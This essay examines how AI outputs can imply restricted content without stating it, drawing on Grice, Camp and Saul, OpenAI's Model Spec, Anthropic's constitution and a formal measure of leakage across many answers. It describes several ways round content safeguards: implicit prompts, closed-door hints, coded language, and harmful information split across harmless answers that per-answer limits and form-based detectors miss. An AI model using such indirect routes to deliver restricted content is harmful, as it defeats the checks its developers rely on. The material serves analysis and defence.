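# Implied and Indirect Expression of Content That AI Models Are Trained to Avoid

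## What it means to convey something without stating it

Companies train AI models to keep certain content out of what they write and draw. A chatbot may decline to write sexual scenes, and an image generator may no longer draw naked bodies. Such models can still imply what they leave out. Implied expression is output that conveys a concept to an ordinary reader or viewer without stating or depicting it. People did this in speech and art long before machines did, and much of the theory comes from philosophers of language writing about human conversation.

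A novelist could write a love scene in three ways. In the outright version, the narrator says that Anna and Tom made love and describes it. In the closed-door version, Anna takes Tom's hand on the stairs and leads him to her room, the door shuts, and the next paragraph begins with them sharing a pot of coffee, Anna wearing Tom's shirt. In the goodnight version, they say goodnight on the landing, go to separate rooms and meet again at breakfast.

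The closed-door version never mentions sex. Readers infer it from the hand, the door and the shirt, and above all from where the narrator stops, because they know that novelists often skip sex scenes. One adult may picture much of the scene, another may merely note that sex happened, and a six-year-old may think the characters were tired, which is why the definition refers to an ordinary reader. The goodnight version has the same stairs and the same breakfast but doesn't imply sex, so a program that searched for stairs and bedrooms couldn't distinguish the two.

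### Four forms

Implied nudity is the closest visual equivalent of the closed-door scene. A picture shows a person's bare shoulders above a bedsheet, and the viewer infers that the person is naked underneath.

A pastiche is a new work that imitates the recognisable style of an artist or studio without copying any particular work. It conveys its source through resemblance. Only people who have seen a studio's films will recognise the faces and colours in a drawing that imitates them, and they do so at once, without reasoning.

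A euphemism is a milder or indirect substitute for a direct expression, such as "passed away" for "died". Both parties have to know the phrase for it to work. Coded expression, or the dog whistle, relies on vocabulary that fewer people know. It has a second, usually hostile, meaning for an informed audience and sounds ordinary to everyone else.

Several harmless answers can together reveal something that none of them states. Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to keep Maria's surprise party secret. Maria asks it whether her husband is free on Saturday night (he isn't), when her sister's flight lands (Saturday at noon) and how many folding chairs are in the garage (forty). No single answer gives the party away, but Maria learns of it from all three together. Governments have long recognised this problem. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed officials to classify a compilation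 of unclassified items if it revealed an association or relationship that no item revealed alone. For AI models, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes measuring the information leaked over several answers instead of judging each answer by itself.

### Implicature and the cancellation test

The philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of how hearers infer an unstated meaning from a speaker's words. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The reader reasons that the teacher knows the pupil, knows that a reference should contain more, and has still chosen to write one, so he must have an opinion he is reluctant to put on paper. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called what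 a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

The example relies on what Grice named the Cooperative Principle, the general assumption that people who talk to each other have some common purpose and fit their remarks to it. They try to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short of one of these standards, and the speaker shows no sign of having stopped cooperating, the hearer looks for a belief the speaker could hold that would make the remark cooperative after all. By Grice's definition, the speaker has implicated that belief if three conditions are met: the hearer can presume that the speaker is cooperating, the remark fits that presumption only if the speaker holds the belief, and the speaker expects the hearer to be able to work this out.

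The closed-door scene works the same way. If a narrator describes dinner course by course and then skips eight hours, the narrator has told less than the story seemed to call for. The skip makes sense if the couple had sex and the narrator chose not to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that expressing something by leaving it unsaid falls outside Grice's definition of implicature, though it is similar in many ways.

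Grice also supplied a test for separating what is implied from what is said, which is whether the speaker can cancel it. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without self-contradiction. The setting can also cancel an implicature, for instance when everyone present knows that the speaker is understating. In the closed-door scene, the novelist can consistently add that Anna and Tom sat up until four arguing about the sale of the house, and that she borrowed the shirt after spilling wine on her own. Adding to the outright version that they never touched each other would make the story contradictory. The test works for most purposes, but there are odd exceptions. A mathematician might imply that a man's age is a prime number by giving it as 67, and could not then truthfully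 deny that it is prime.

Grice's test of whether an implication can be cancelled without contradiction gives very different results for the four forms. Implied nudity passes because a wider frame could show a strapless swimsuit. For euphemisms, the result depends on how conventional the phrase has become. "They spent the night together, but nothing happened" is fine, while "he passed away, but he's alive" is a contradiction. Grice allowed that an implicature may become part of a phrase's conventional meaning, and a euphemism that has changed in this way simply states its content in gentler words. With pastiche, a caption can cancel the suggestion that the studio made the picture, but the picture still looks just as much like the studio's work. And if the assistant tells Maria that it isn't saying there is a party, the forty chairs in the garage are still evidence of one. Cancelling withdraws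 a speaker's commitment but doesn't remove evidence the hearer already has, so Grice's theory has much less to offer on divided information than on closed-door scenes.

What a speaker implies is often indefinite, which matters to anyone who hopes to count cases of implicature. Grice imagined someone saying of a friend who works in a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet". This may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are crooks. When the list of possible explanations is open-ended, as it often is, two fair-minded readers can disagree about what the speaker implied without either being wrong.

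### Why the speaker can deny it

In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp studies insinuation, in which a speaker says something innocuous to convey something risky. One of her examples is a 1926 newspaper report of Detroit bank robbers who picked up a cashier on the street and asked after his children. They remarked that he had a nice little family and asked if it wouldn't be a pity if anything broke it up. Anyone in the cashier's place would hear a threat in these neighbourly words, but the robbers could always say that they were only asking.

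Such denials often work even when everybody involved knows they are false. Camp argues that this is because the hearer inferred the risky message from unspoken assumptions about tone, setting and character, which are hard to prove to a third party. The speaker then pretends that the conversation rested on other assumptions, under which the same words would have been innocent. She cites the 2017 Senate testimony of James Comey, the former FBI director, who said that he had taken President Trump's "I hope you can let this go" as a direction. Asked whether the president had ordered it, Comey replied, "Not in his words, no." He defended his reading by pointing to the subject, the kind of man he was dealing with and the fact that the two were alone. None of that was in the 28 words the senator had in front of him, and a program that checks text for forbidden content often has little more than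 the words to go on. The philosopher Sam Berstler, whose work MIT News reported in 2026, puts more weight on social norms, by which groups keep a polite official track of conversation apart from a resentful unofficial one and so avoid the open conflict that plain speaking might bring.

Elizabeth Fricker, whom Camp quotes, holds that nobody can ever hold a speaker responsible for an insinuation, because it depends on private intentions. Camp disagrees. On her view, a speaker can deny a message only if some reasonable reading of the words leaves it out. Otherwise the speaker is responsible for it, whatever they claim to have intended. This standard suits AI models better than Grice's definition, which requires a speaker who has beliefs and expects the hearer to work them out. Whether a language model does anything like this is disputed, but researchers can find out what reasonable readers take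 from a text by asking them.

Many people also feel that implying something false is morally better than stating it. In a much-discussed case, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday in good health and knows that he was killed soon afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true, but it deceives her just as much. According to Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, all sides agree that lying and misleading differ, but they disagree about whether the difference matters morally. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she argues that it mostly doesn't: other things being equal, and outside a few special contexts, misleading someone is no better than lying to them. If she is right, a rule that forbids a model to state a falsehood but lets it imply the same falsehood draws the line in the wrong place.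 The argument applies only partly to other kinds of content. Lying and misleading can leave the hearer with the same false belief, but a scene that stops at the bedroom door is quite different to read from an explicit one.

Dog whistles are even harder for the theory to explain. Saul's *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) describes some that work as a private code. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union address, fundamentalist Christians could recognise a phrase they use for the power of Christ, while most other listeners heard ordinary uplifting language. An ordinary reader misses the coded meaning, so anyone judging such a phrase has to ask what the informed audience would understand by it.

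Other dog whistles work on people who don't notice them. In an experiment that Saul reports, Hurwitz and Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. A separate group got the same question about "violent inner city criminals". People's views on race strongly influenced their answers when the question included "inner city", but had no relationship to their answers otherwise. Saul argues that the phrase leads people to apply attitudes they already hold, without communicating any particular proposition. Such phrases have the same effect when people repeat them without knowing what they do. A language model that picked up "inner city" from news stories could presumably have this effect too, without anyone intending it. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that deniability helps manipulative speech of this kind spread and makes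 it appear more acceptable.

### Disguised content and implicit prompts

Implied expression is easy to confuse with disguised content, which is forbidden content stated in full but in another form, such as a cipher or another language. A reader can recover it by a fixed rule. For example, a reader who knows Morse code can read an explicit love scene written in it without having to infer anything the narrator left out. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a rule on disguised content in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The distinction is less clear for vocabulary, since a code word with one settled meaning for a small group is very nearly a cipher.

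An implicit prompt is a request that does not name the concept it tends to produce. For example, "Continue the story from the moment the door closes" does not mention sex, but a model might respond with an explicit scene. Models also sometimes respond to an explicit request for a sex scene with one that only implies the sex. A test that varies only the wording of requests therefore measures something different from a test of what the outputs convey, even if both are called tests of "implicit" content.

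### How developers keep content out

Developers have five main methods. They can filter the training data so that the concept rarely or never appears in it. They can train the model on sample requests paired with refusals. They can score the model's outputs and adjust the model towards those that score well, using reward and penalty. They can edit the weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, as researchers do in concept erasure for image generators. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add an output filter, a separate program that blocks finished outputs.

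Each method depends on a detector to decide whether an item contains the unwanted concept. The detector can be a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), another AI model acting as judge, or a group of people. Its decisions determine which data to drop, which requests to refuse and which outputs to mark down. Weight editing depends on the detector less directly. Researchers often start with a word or a set of pictures that represents the concept, then need a detector to check whether the edit removed it.

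Whether a detector flags implied nudity depends on where its category ends. Hive's *Visual Moderation* documents a commercial image classifier whose "female nudity" class does not flag an undressed woman who covers herself with her hands. The classifier's broader class for explicit images does flag full nudity, even where the genitals and nipples are covered or out of view. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a separate "Implied Nudity" label, which it files under non-explicit nudity. If a developer penalised an image generator using only Hive's "female nudity" class, the generator could keep producing images of the covered woman without penalty.

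## What published rules for AI models say about implied content

A behavioural target is a written or trained description of how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes a long one, the Model Spec, and so does Anthropic, whose document for its Claude models is called Claude's constitution. Neither company has a general rule on implied expression, but both have rules that bear on it, and how those rules treat it varies a good deal with the content.

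These documents are evidence of what a company intends, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company usually aims the Spec up to three months ahead of its current models. It also gives reasons why models fall short, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

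### Disguise, explicitness and detail in the Model Spec

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sorts the content that OpenAI's models should not generate into three groups. Prohibited content, which consists only of sexual content involving minors, is never acceptable. Restricted content includes dangerous technical information and sensitive personal data. A model may handle it only when users supply it and ask for something like a translation. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in some settings, including medical and historical ones.

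Under a clause that applies to all of this, providing disallowed content "in disguised form ..." counts the same as providing it directly. The "etc." covers other disguises, but probably not hints. The closed-door version of Anna and Tom's night, for example, contains no explicit scene to recover.

OpenAI's worked example on erotica supports this reading. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and OpenAI gives one answer it approves of and one it doesn't. In the approved answer, the model says it can't write sexually explicit content and offers a story that is "non-graphic but still steamy". Both stories open with the same sentence about the sexual tension between the passengers and differ only in a bracketed note, which describes the continuation as explicit in one and non-explicit in the other. Readers can still tell what the approved story is about, so the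 subject itself is allowed. OpenAI says it usually picks examples near an important decision boundary, so this pair probably marks the line it had in mind, which is explicit detail.

In the Spec's example on extremist propaganda, a user asks for a sample of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of the harm. Both of OpenAI's sample answers quote the same antisemitic slogan. In the approved answer, the model identifies it as an excerpt from a propaganda leaflet and explains that such language dehumanises people. In the other, the model presents it as a common slogan of the 1930s and adds nothing more. Unlike the train stories, which describe roughly the same events in different detail, these answers use the same offensive words to convey different things.

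OpenAI forbids its models from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. A model may describe an illegal drug in general terms and explain its dangers, but may not give a recipe with quantities and temperatures, even to someone who says the question is historical. OpenAI is worried about what a reader could do with the answer, but a model can't observe that, so OpenAI limits the level of detail instead.

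OpenAI admits that the stand-in is imperfect. Under its rules, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. It regards the thief's conduct as human misuse, which it can punish by acting against the account. The same difficulty arises when several harmless answers add up to a harmful one. The ban on actionable steps includes no method for taking into account what a user has learned from earlier answers.

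The rule on sexual content involving minors is much stricter. It covers fiction as well as reality, and no user or developer can override it. A model may discuss the subject factually and non-graphically in educational settings, including in accounts of abuse that someone suffered. When a user asks for a story with such content, the approved reply is to refuse and offer to write about the psychological and legal consequences instead, without sexual detail. Unlike in the train example, the reply doesn't include a suggestive version. OpenAI doesn't state a principle, but the two replies together suggest that a model may replace a sex scene with a hint only when everyone involved is an adult.

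### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists "romantic or sexualized roleplay" separately from "graphic or explicit content" among the areas that call for extra care, so a scene can fall under the principles without being graphic. Fox News reported that the principles rule out immersive romance and first-person intimacy with teenagers, and bar sexual or violent roleplay "even when non-graphic". OpenAI's teen-safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that other developers can use to check content, also cover graphic sexual content and romantic or violent roleplay separately.

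Roleplay differs from a story because the user takes part in it. A teenager who reads about Anna and Tom going upstairs is an observer. If a chatbot plays Tom and takes the teenager's hand on the stairs, it is courting the teenager, even if the scene ends before anything graphic happens.

Later changes fit this explanation. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT would no longer be allowed to use romantic language or terms of endearment with teenagers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, OpenAI also tells the model not to call itself a friend. Terms like "sweetheart" aren't sexual content, so the concern is more likely attachment. OpenAI had already addressed that concern for users of all ages. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a section from October 2025 that discourages language that could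 contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

A non-graphic romantic roleplay may therefore be allowed with a 30-year-old user but not with a 15-year-old. A company has to know a user's age to apply such a rule, so OpenAI estimates it. In its December 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it would give people the under-18 version when it wasn't confident of their age, and let adults verify theirs. Some adults will presumably get the under-18 version by mistake.

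### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models now need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that minimising harm now means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Those consequences could in principle include what a reader pieces together from a hint or a series of answers.

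In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged and the red-line principles unchanged. The red lines are a short list of commitments that include never letting models facilitate child abuse, such as the creation of sexual abuse material, or the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. At least the core of those two bans has therefore carried over.

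The disguised-content clause and the train story are less certain to have survived word for word. OpenAI's release note, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, mentions neither. It lists clearer explanations, adjusted defaults and the removal of most style guidance. A short summary could easily leave out a change of this size, so both passages are best read as OpenAI's position in October 2025. The note also doesn't announce any loosening of the rules for teenagers, which OpenAI had tightened only ten weeks earlier.

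Mowshowitz also reports a new instruction that the model should not get around restrictions or prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. It is part of a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. For example, if a company tells its model not to email customers and the model gets another program to send the emails, the model has followed the letter of the instruction but defeated its purpose.

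This instruction concerns actions and is not a general rule against implied content. Whether a hint circumvents a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. OpenAI allowed non-graphic love stories in 2025, so a closed-door scene did not circumvent a restriction. If a business told a model to keep an unannounced product secret, however, a broad hint about the product would clearly circumvent the restriction. A model that follows the new instruction still has to work out the purpose of each restriction, and examples of hard cases would help. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers.

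### Judgment and honesty in Claude's constitution

OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people to read and argue about. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They grant that rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for users to talk the model into behaving badly. But rules don't anticipate every situation. They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule where it serves no purpose. If Claude always recommended professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

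Under this approach, when a novelist asks Claude for a love scene, Claude has to consider the setting and the novelist's aim, because no clause separates steamy from explicit. This suits implied expression in one respect, because the meaning of a hint also depends on context. But it makes the result harder to predict, a drawback that Askell and colleagues accept.

According to Anthropic's constitution, firm rules make the most sense when errors are very costly, when there is reason to doubt that individual judgment is robust enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked a firm commitment. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions include serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties and the generation of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic and OpenAI start from different theories of how to guide a model, but their firmest rules cover much the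 same things.

Under the constitution's honesty standards, Claude should basically never deceive the people it interacts with, including by deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. A doctor bound by the same rule could not tell the dying woman "I saw him yesterday and he was fine". Saul's argument that misleading is mostly no better than lying leads to the same conclusion.

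The rule allows Claude to withhold information. When Maria asks about Saturday, an assistant that follows it could decline to discuss her husband's plans, but it could not lie that he has to work late or try to mislead her by mentioning, truthfully, that he has been looking for a plumber. Declining is itself a clue, so an assistant that never misleads anyone will sometimes have trouble keeping a secret from a person who asks the right questions.

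This rule covers only false impressions. It doesn't apply to a closed-door love scene, which gives the reader the impression the novelist intends without deceiving anyone.

### Form, meaning and effect

Applying a rule on form requires examining only what an output states or depicts. OpenAI's distinction between the two train stories is a rule on form. Its clause on disguised content is too, although applying it also requires decoding the content.

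Applying a rule about meaning requires judging what a reader would gather from the output, given its tone and setting. The propaganda example and the constitution's ban on misleading people both involve this judgment.

A rule on effect concerns what a reader can do after seeing the output, or what is likely to happen to somebody as a result. Whether an output breaks such a rule depends partly on facts outside it, such as what the reader already knew. For example, OpenAI lets a model translate or summarise restricted material that a user has supplied, on the reasoning that the user already has the material and so doing this adds little risk.

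Developers often write rules about the form of a response to control its effect. OpenAI bans quantities and temperatures to stop people from making drugs, and bans terms of endearment with teenagers, apparently to prevent unhealthy attachment. Form is by far the easiest thing to check, but these rules give the wrong result when the form of a response doesn't predict its effect, as with the shopkeeper's list.

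The table shows how each type of rule applies to the four forms of implied expression, assuming that a developer wants to exclude what is implied.

| | Rule on form | Rule on meaning | Rule on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implied nudity** (bare shoulders above a sheet) | Permits it, since no naked body is in view | Forbids it, since viewers take the person to be naked | Depends on who is in the picture: an invented adult, or a real person who never agreed to it |
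| **Pastiche** | Permits it if the rule covers only copies of particular works | Forbids it if viewers recognise the studio | Depends on whether the picture deceives buyers or takes work from the artist |
| **Euphemism and coded expression** | Permits it unless the phrase is on a list | Forbids it, if the judge knows what the intended audience understands | Depends on the phrase: "passed away" harms nobody, while a coded slur may |
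| **Harmless answers that add up** | Permits every answer | Usually permits every answer, since none conveys the secret alone | Forbids the answer that lets the reader work out the rest |

Only a rule on effect reliably catches information divided across several answers, and only if somebody tracks what the earlier answers revealed. Pastiche fits the scheme least well because a style is directly visible in a picture, so a developer could write a rule on form that names the style. Some company rules on artists' styles come close to this.

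How a model handles coded expression depends largely on how it interprets broad wording. OpenAI forbids hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes", which seems broad enough to cover dog whistles, but all the examples in that section are overt. In one, a user asks for an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn that says "no white people", and the approved answer leaves those words out. None of the examples covers a case where the model leaves out the words but describes the household so that every reader understands white people are not welcome. That advertisement would comply with a rule that bans only explicit wording but would break one that also bans implied meaning.

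### Should implication count as the content?

A developer that bans certain content from a model's output can treat implying that content as producing it. OpenAI already treats text in cipher the same as plain text, because the reader ends up with the same text. Camp's bank cashier was in as much danger when the robbers spoke politely about his children as he would have been if they had threatened him openly. If a hint leaves the reader with the same idea as an explicit statement, allowing the hint seems arbitrary.

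The objection to banning implied content is that it would rule out far too much. A wedding night in a novel implies sex, as does a pregnancy. A history teacher could not explain the euphemisms that officials used for mass murder without conveying what they meant. The ban would also rule out the train story that OpenAI approved. Askell and colleagues write that an unhelpful answer is never "trivially safe", and a model that refused all of this would be unhelpful to many people for little gain.

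A defender of the view can narrow it by counting implication only where no reasonable reading leaves the content out, which is Camp's standard for holding speakers responsible, and by making exceptions for education and art. That standard protects writers whose words are ambiguous, but it doesn't protect the passage about Anna and Tom, because any adult reader knows what happened behind the door. An exception for art wide enough to allow that passage would also allow much of what the developer wanted to remove. The view works best where a developer is also willing to give up fiction that implies the content. The clearest case is sexual content involving minors, and even there OpenAI allows factual discussion.

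The opposite view is that implication is an acceptable substitute for explicit content. With sex and gore, many people object to the explicitness itself, and a reader who would put down a novel with graphic scenes may be happy with one that only implies them. The user gets most of what they asked for, and a checker needs to look only at the words on the page. This view also fits the safe completions that OpenAI adopted in place of flat refusals, in which a model helps as far as a safety limit allows.

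Other harms, however, are just as great when the speaker only implies something. A veiled threat still frightens people, and the doctor's careful sentence leaves the mother with the same false belief as a lie. Implication may even be worse, because the speaker can deny it, and Fus Holmedal argues that deniability helps manipulative speech spread. A company whose rules permitted anything implied could truthfully say that its model had never threatened anyone. Someone who holds this view can reply that separate rules against abuse, hatred and deception would deal with such cases, and they would if they covered what the model conveys as well as what it states. But the view would then be a different one, that implication is an acceptable substitute only for some kinds of content.

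The position with the best case is that whether a rule should cover form or meaning depends on where the harm lies. If people object to the depiction, as with sex between fictional adults, a rule on form is enough, and a story can imply the sex without showing it. Threats, hatred and deception do their harm through the message, so they need a rule on meaning. The harm from dangerous information depends on what the reader can do with it. An oblique remark that supplies the one missing step in a procedure is harmful, even though a blunt statement that a substance is explosive may not be. Neither company states this as a general principle, but most of the rules in the October 2025 Model Spec fit it.

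The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930, which the American film studios adopted to regulate themselves, was an earlier mixed rule that required suggestion in some cases and banned it in others. It allowed seduction where the plot needed it, but said it should "never be more than suggested". It also banned obscenity by suggestion, "even when likely to be understood only by part of the audience", which would cover a dog whistle. The Code prohibited showing the methods of theft and safe-cracking in detail, since audiences might imitate them.

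The Code's history also illustrates the main objection to this position, which is that nobody can be sure in advance what will pass. In 1942 Joseph Breen, who ran the office that enforced the Code, complained that the script of *Casablanca* suggested a sexual affair between Rick and Ilsa. He proposed replacing a fade-out with a dissolve and keeping any bed or couch out of the next scene. A screenwriter could hardly have deduced from the Code's text that a fade-out was less acceptable than a dissolve. A model that weighed harm afresh in every conversation might draw equally fine distinctions, and draw them differently for different users. OpenAI says one reason for having specific rules is that they reduce variation in a model's answers to similar requests.

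The best reply is that the developer can do most of the weighing beforehand. For each kind of content, it can decide whether the harm lies in the form, the meaning or the effect, choose a rule to match, and publish that rule with examples. The model can then apply one definite rule to love scenes and another to threats. Rules on meaning still leave some uncertainty, because readers disagree about what remarks like Grice's "he hasn't been to prison yet" imply. For the most serious content, a developer can accept more false alarms in exchange for a rule that is hard to argue with, which is roughly what both companies have done.

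This reply is weakest where people disagree about the harm itself. A picture that implies a real woman is naked may humiliate her much as an explicit one would, though laws on intimate images have often depended on what is visible. An illustrator may think a pastiche takes away income, while a fan considers it a harmless tribute. A more intelligent model would not settle such disputes, and OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence alone doesn't determine which ethical tradeoffs to make. The developer has to choose, and publishing the rule at least lets people on both sides see that choice.

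## Theory: information spread over many harmless answers

A limit on each answer, such as the Model Spec's limit on actionable detail, doesn't cap what a reader can learn by combining several answers.

Military planners faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a paper on private facts that outsiders can infer from public records, cites an audit of routine flight filings. An adversary had used the filings to anticipate a third of bombing missions. Changes to the filings cut that share to one in twenty.

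### Measuring leakage

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* defines impermissible information leakage (IIL) with this formula:

```
IIL = p(a*|h,q) × log2[ p(a*|h,q) / p(a*|q) ]
```

`q` is a question that the model should not help anyone answer, and `a*` is its correct answer. `h` is the record of what the reader asked and what the model replied. `p(a*|q)` is the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer before asking the model anything, and `p(a*|h,q)` is the probability the reader assigns to it afterwards. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

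The logarithm in the formula is the gain in the log-probability of the forbidden answer, which is one bit for each doubling of the probability. The logarithm alone would score a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both multiply the probability by nine. But a reader is fairly sure of the answer at 0.9 and still has almost no idea at 0.009. The formula therefore multiplies the logarithm by the final probability, which gives about 2.85 bits for the first leak and about 0.03 for the second.

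### The prize in one of eight boxes

Suppose a game-show host has put a prize in one of eight boxes, numbered 1 to 8, and must not reveal which. A contestant asks whether the number is above 4, whether it is even, and whether it is one of 1, 2, 5 and 6. The prize is in box 6, so the host truthfully says yes each time. Each answer halves the number of possible boxes, and the third leaves only box 6.

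| Answers so far | Boxes left | Probability of the right box | Gain in log-probability | Leakage (IIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One | 4 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |
| Two | 2 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

If the host may not reveal more than two bits in any one answer, all three answers are allowed, because each reveals only one bit. But after hearing all three, the contestant knows where the prize is.

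A stricter limit on each answer only slows the contestant down. The answer "it isn't in box 1" alone raises the log-probability of the right box by just 0.19 bits, but seven such answers, each ruling out a different box, leave only the right one. The gap between separate and joint checks looks even wider under the leakage formula. A checker who measured each of the three original answers as if the contestant had heard nothing else would record 0.25 bits for each, or 0.75 bits in total, while the three answers together leak 3 bits, four times as much.

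Some answers reveal nothing until the reader combines them. Suppose the host tosses a coin out of sight. One answer is that the coin landed heads. Another is that the prize is in an even-numbered box if the coin landed heads and an odd-numbered one if it landed tails. Neither answer alone changes any box's probability of holding the prize, but together they rule out four boxes. Both answers would satisfy even a limit of zero bits per answer.

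*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proves that if each answer leaks at most ε bits on average over the possible replies, then k answers together leak at most k × ε bits on average, plus an extra amount. The extra amount accounts for dependence between the answers, as in the coin example, and is zero when the hidden fact determines every answer, as the box number determines the three original ones. The host's limit of two bits per answer therefore guarantees only that three answers leak at most six bits, twice the three bits needed to find the prize.

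### Withholding answers at random

To keep the total down, a developer has to lower the limit for each answer as the number of answers grows. The paper gives the example of a defence that withholds answers at random. The model gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The developer sets *t* to ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak on average. If the result is more than 1, no answer needs withholding.

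The blanks must be random so that a blank is not itself a clue. If a host went silent whenever the true answer was yes, and only then, silence would mean yes and a reply would mean no. *Reading Is Not Leaking* applies the same reasoning to public records: "Altering a leaky signal is a signal", so anyone testing a defence should assume that the adversary knows about the change.

Suppose the host is willing to let the contestant learn 1.5 bits on average from three yes-or-no questions, or 0.5 bits from each. A yes-or-no answer can leak up to one bit on average, so the host answers each question with probability one half, which keeps the average over many games within the limit. But in one game out of eight, the host answers all three questions and the contestant knows the box. The guarantee limits only the average leak, not the leak in any particular conversation, which is a serious weakness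 if a single complete set of instructions could do great harm.

This protection makes the model less useful to honest users. If a blank is worth nothing to them, the model's expected value falls to a fraction *t* of what it was, which in this game is half. To cut the average leak from 1.5 bits to 0.15, the host must lower *t* to one in twenty, so nineteen out of twenty questions get a blank. The same happens if the host keeps the limit of 1.5 bits but allows thirty questions instead of three.

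The paper also proves a limit that applies to every defence that keeps each answer's leakage below ε, including better-designed ones that might withhold less from people whose questions are unrelated to the forbidden answer. What an honest user learns from an answer can't exceed ε plus two other amounts. One is how uncertain somebody who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about the honest question. The other is how much a would-be misuser learns from the reply about permitted matters.

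Suppose boxes 1 to 4 are on the left of the stage, and a stagehand needs to know which side the prize is on so that she can light it. Anyone who knew the box would know the side, so both extra amounts are zero and she can learn no more than ε. A visitor who asks when the studio closes can still get a full answer, because the box number has no bearing on closing time. The unavoidable loss of information therefore affects people whose honest questions are close to the forbidden one, like the shopkeeper who wants to know how shoplifters work.

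### What the reader already knows

Leakage depends on the reader as well as the answer. Telling a contestant that the prize is in an even-numbered box leaks a full bit if she has overheard that it is in box 5 or box 6, but only a quarter of a bit if she starts with eight possible boxes. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* therefore requires the limit to hold for every reader in a specified collection, which the developer chooses. If the collection includes people who lack only one last detail, almost any relevant answer could be dangerous.

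Data privacy researchers ran into the same difficulty. Early attempts to anonymise records removed names, but outsiders could still identify people from unusual combinations of attributes, especially if they had background information. The standard response, differential privacy, adds noise to published results so that no one person's record affects them much. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the adversary has at least a certain number of bits of uncertainty about the data. In the box game, a player has three bits of uncertainty when all eight boxes seem equally likely, and one bit when choosing between two equally likely boxes. On simple test problems, this assumption gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than classical differential privacy.

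A statistics office may be able to justify an estimate of how little outsiders know about its data. A chatbot company would find it much harder to make such an estimate about its users, because a schoolchild and a professional chemist can type the same question, and the company usually can't tell what either of them already knows.

### Who defines the forbidden answer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* used multiple-choice questions with one correct option, so it was clear exactly what information to protect. The reader was an AI model, whose probabilities could be calculated directly. Outside such a test, a forbidden question may have countless acceptable answers, and a human reader's probabilities can't be calculated directly.

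The formula also requires somebody to write down the forbidden questions in advance. In the surprise-party example, the family could tell the assistant to protect the party. But for misuse in general, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know every harmful aim beforehand. They conclude that benchmark results, including their own, probably overestimate how safe a system is.

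### Whose answers to add up

The bound covers all the answers a reader receives from any source, but a company sees only the answers it gives. If the contestant hears two answers from one host and the third from another, neither host has given away more than two bits, and neither has a full record of what the contestant has learned.

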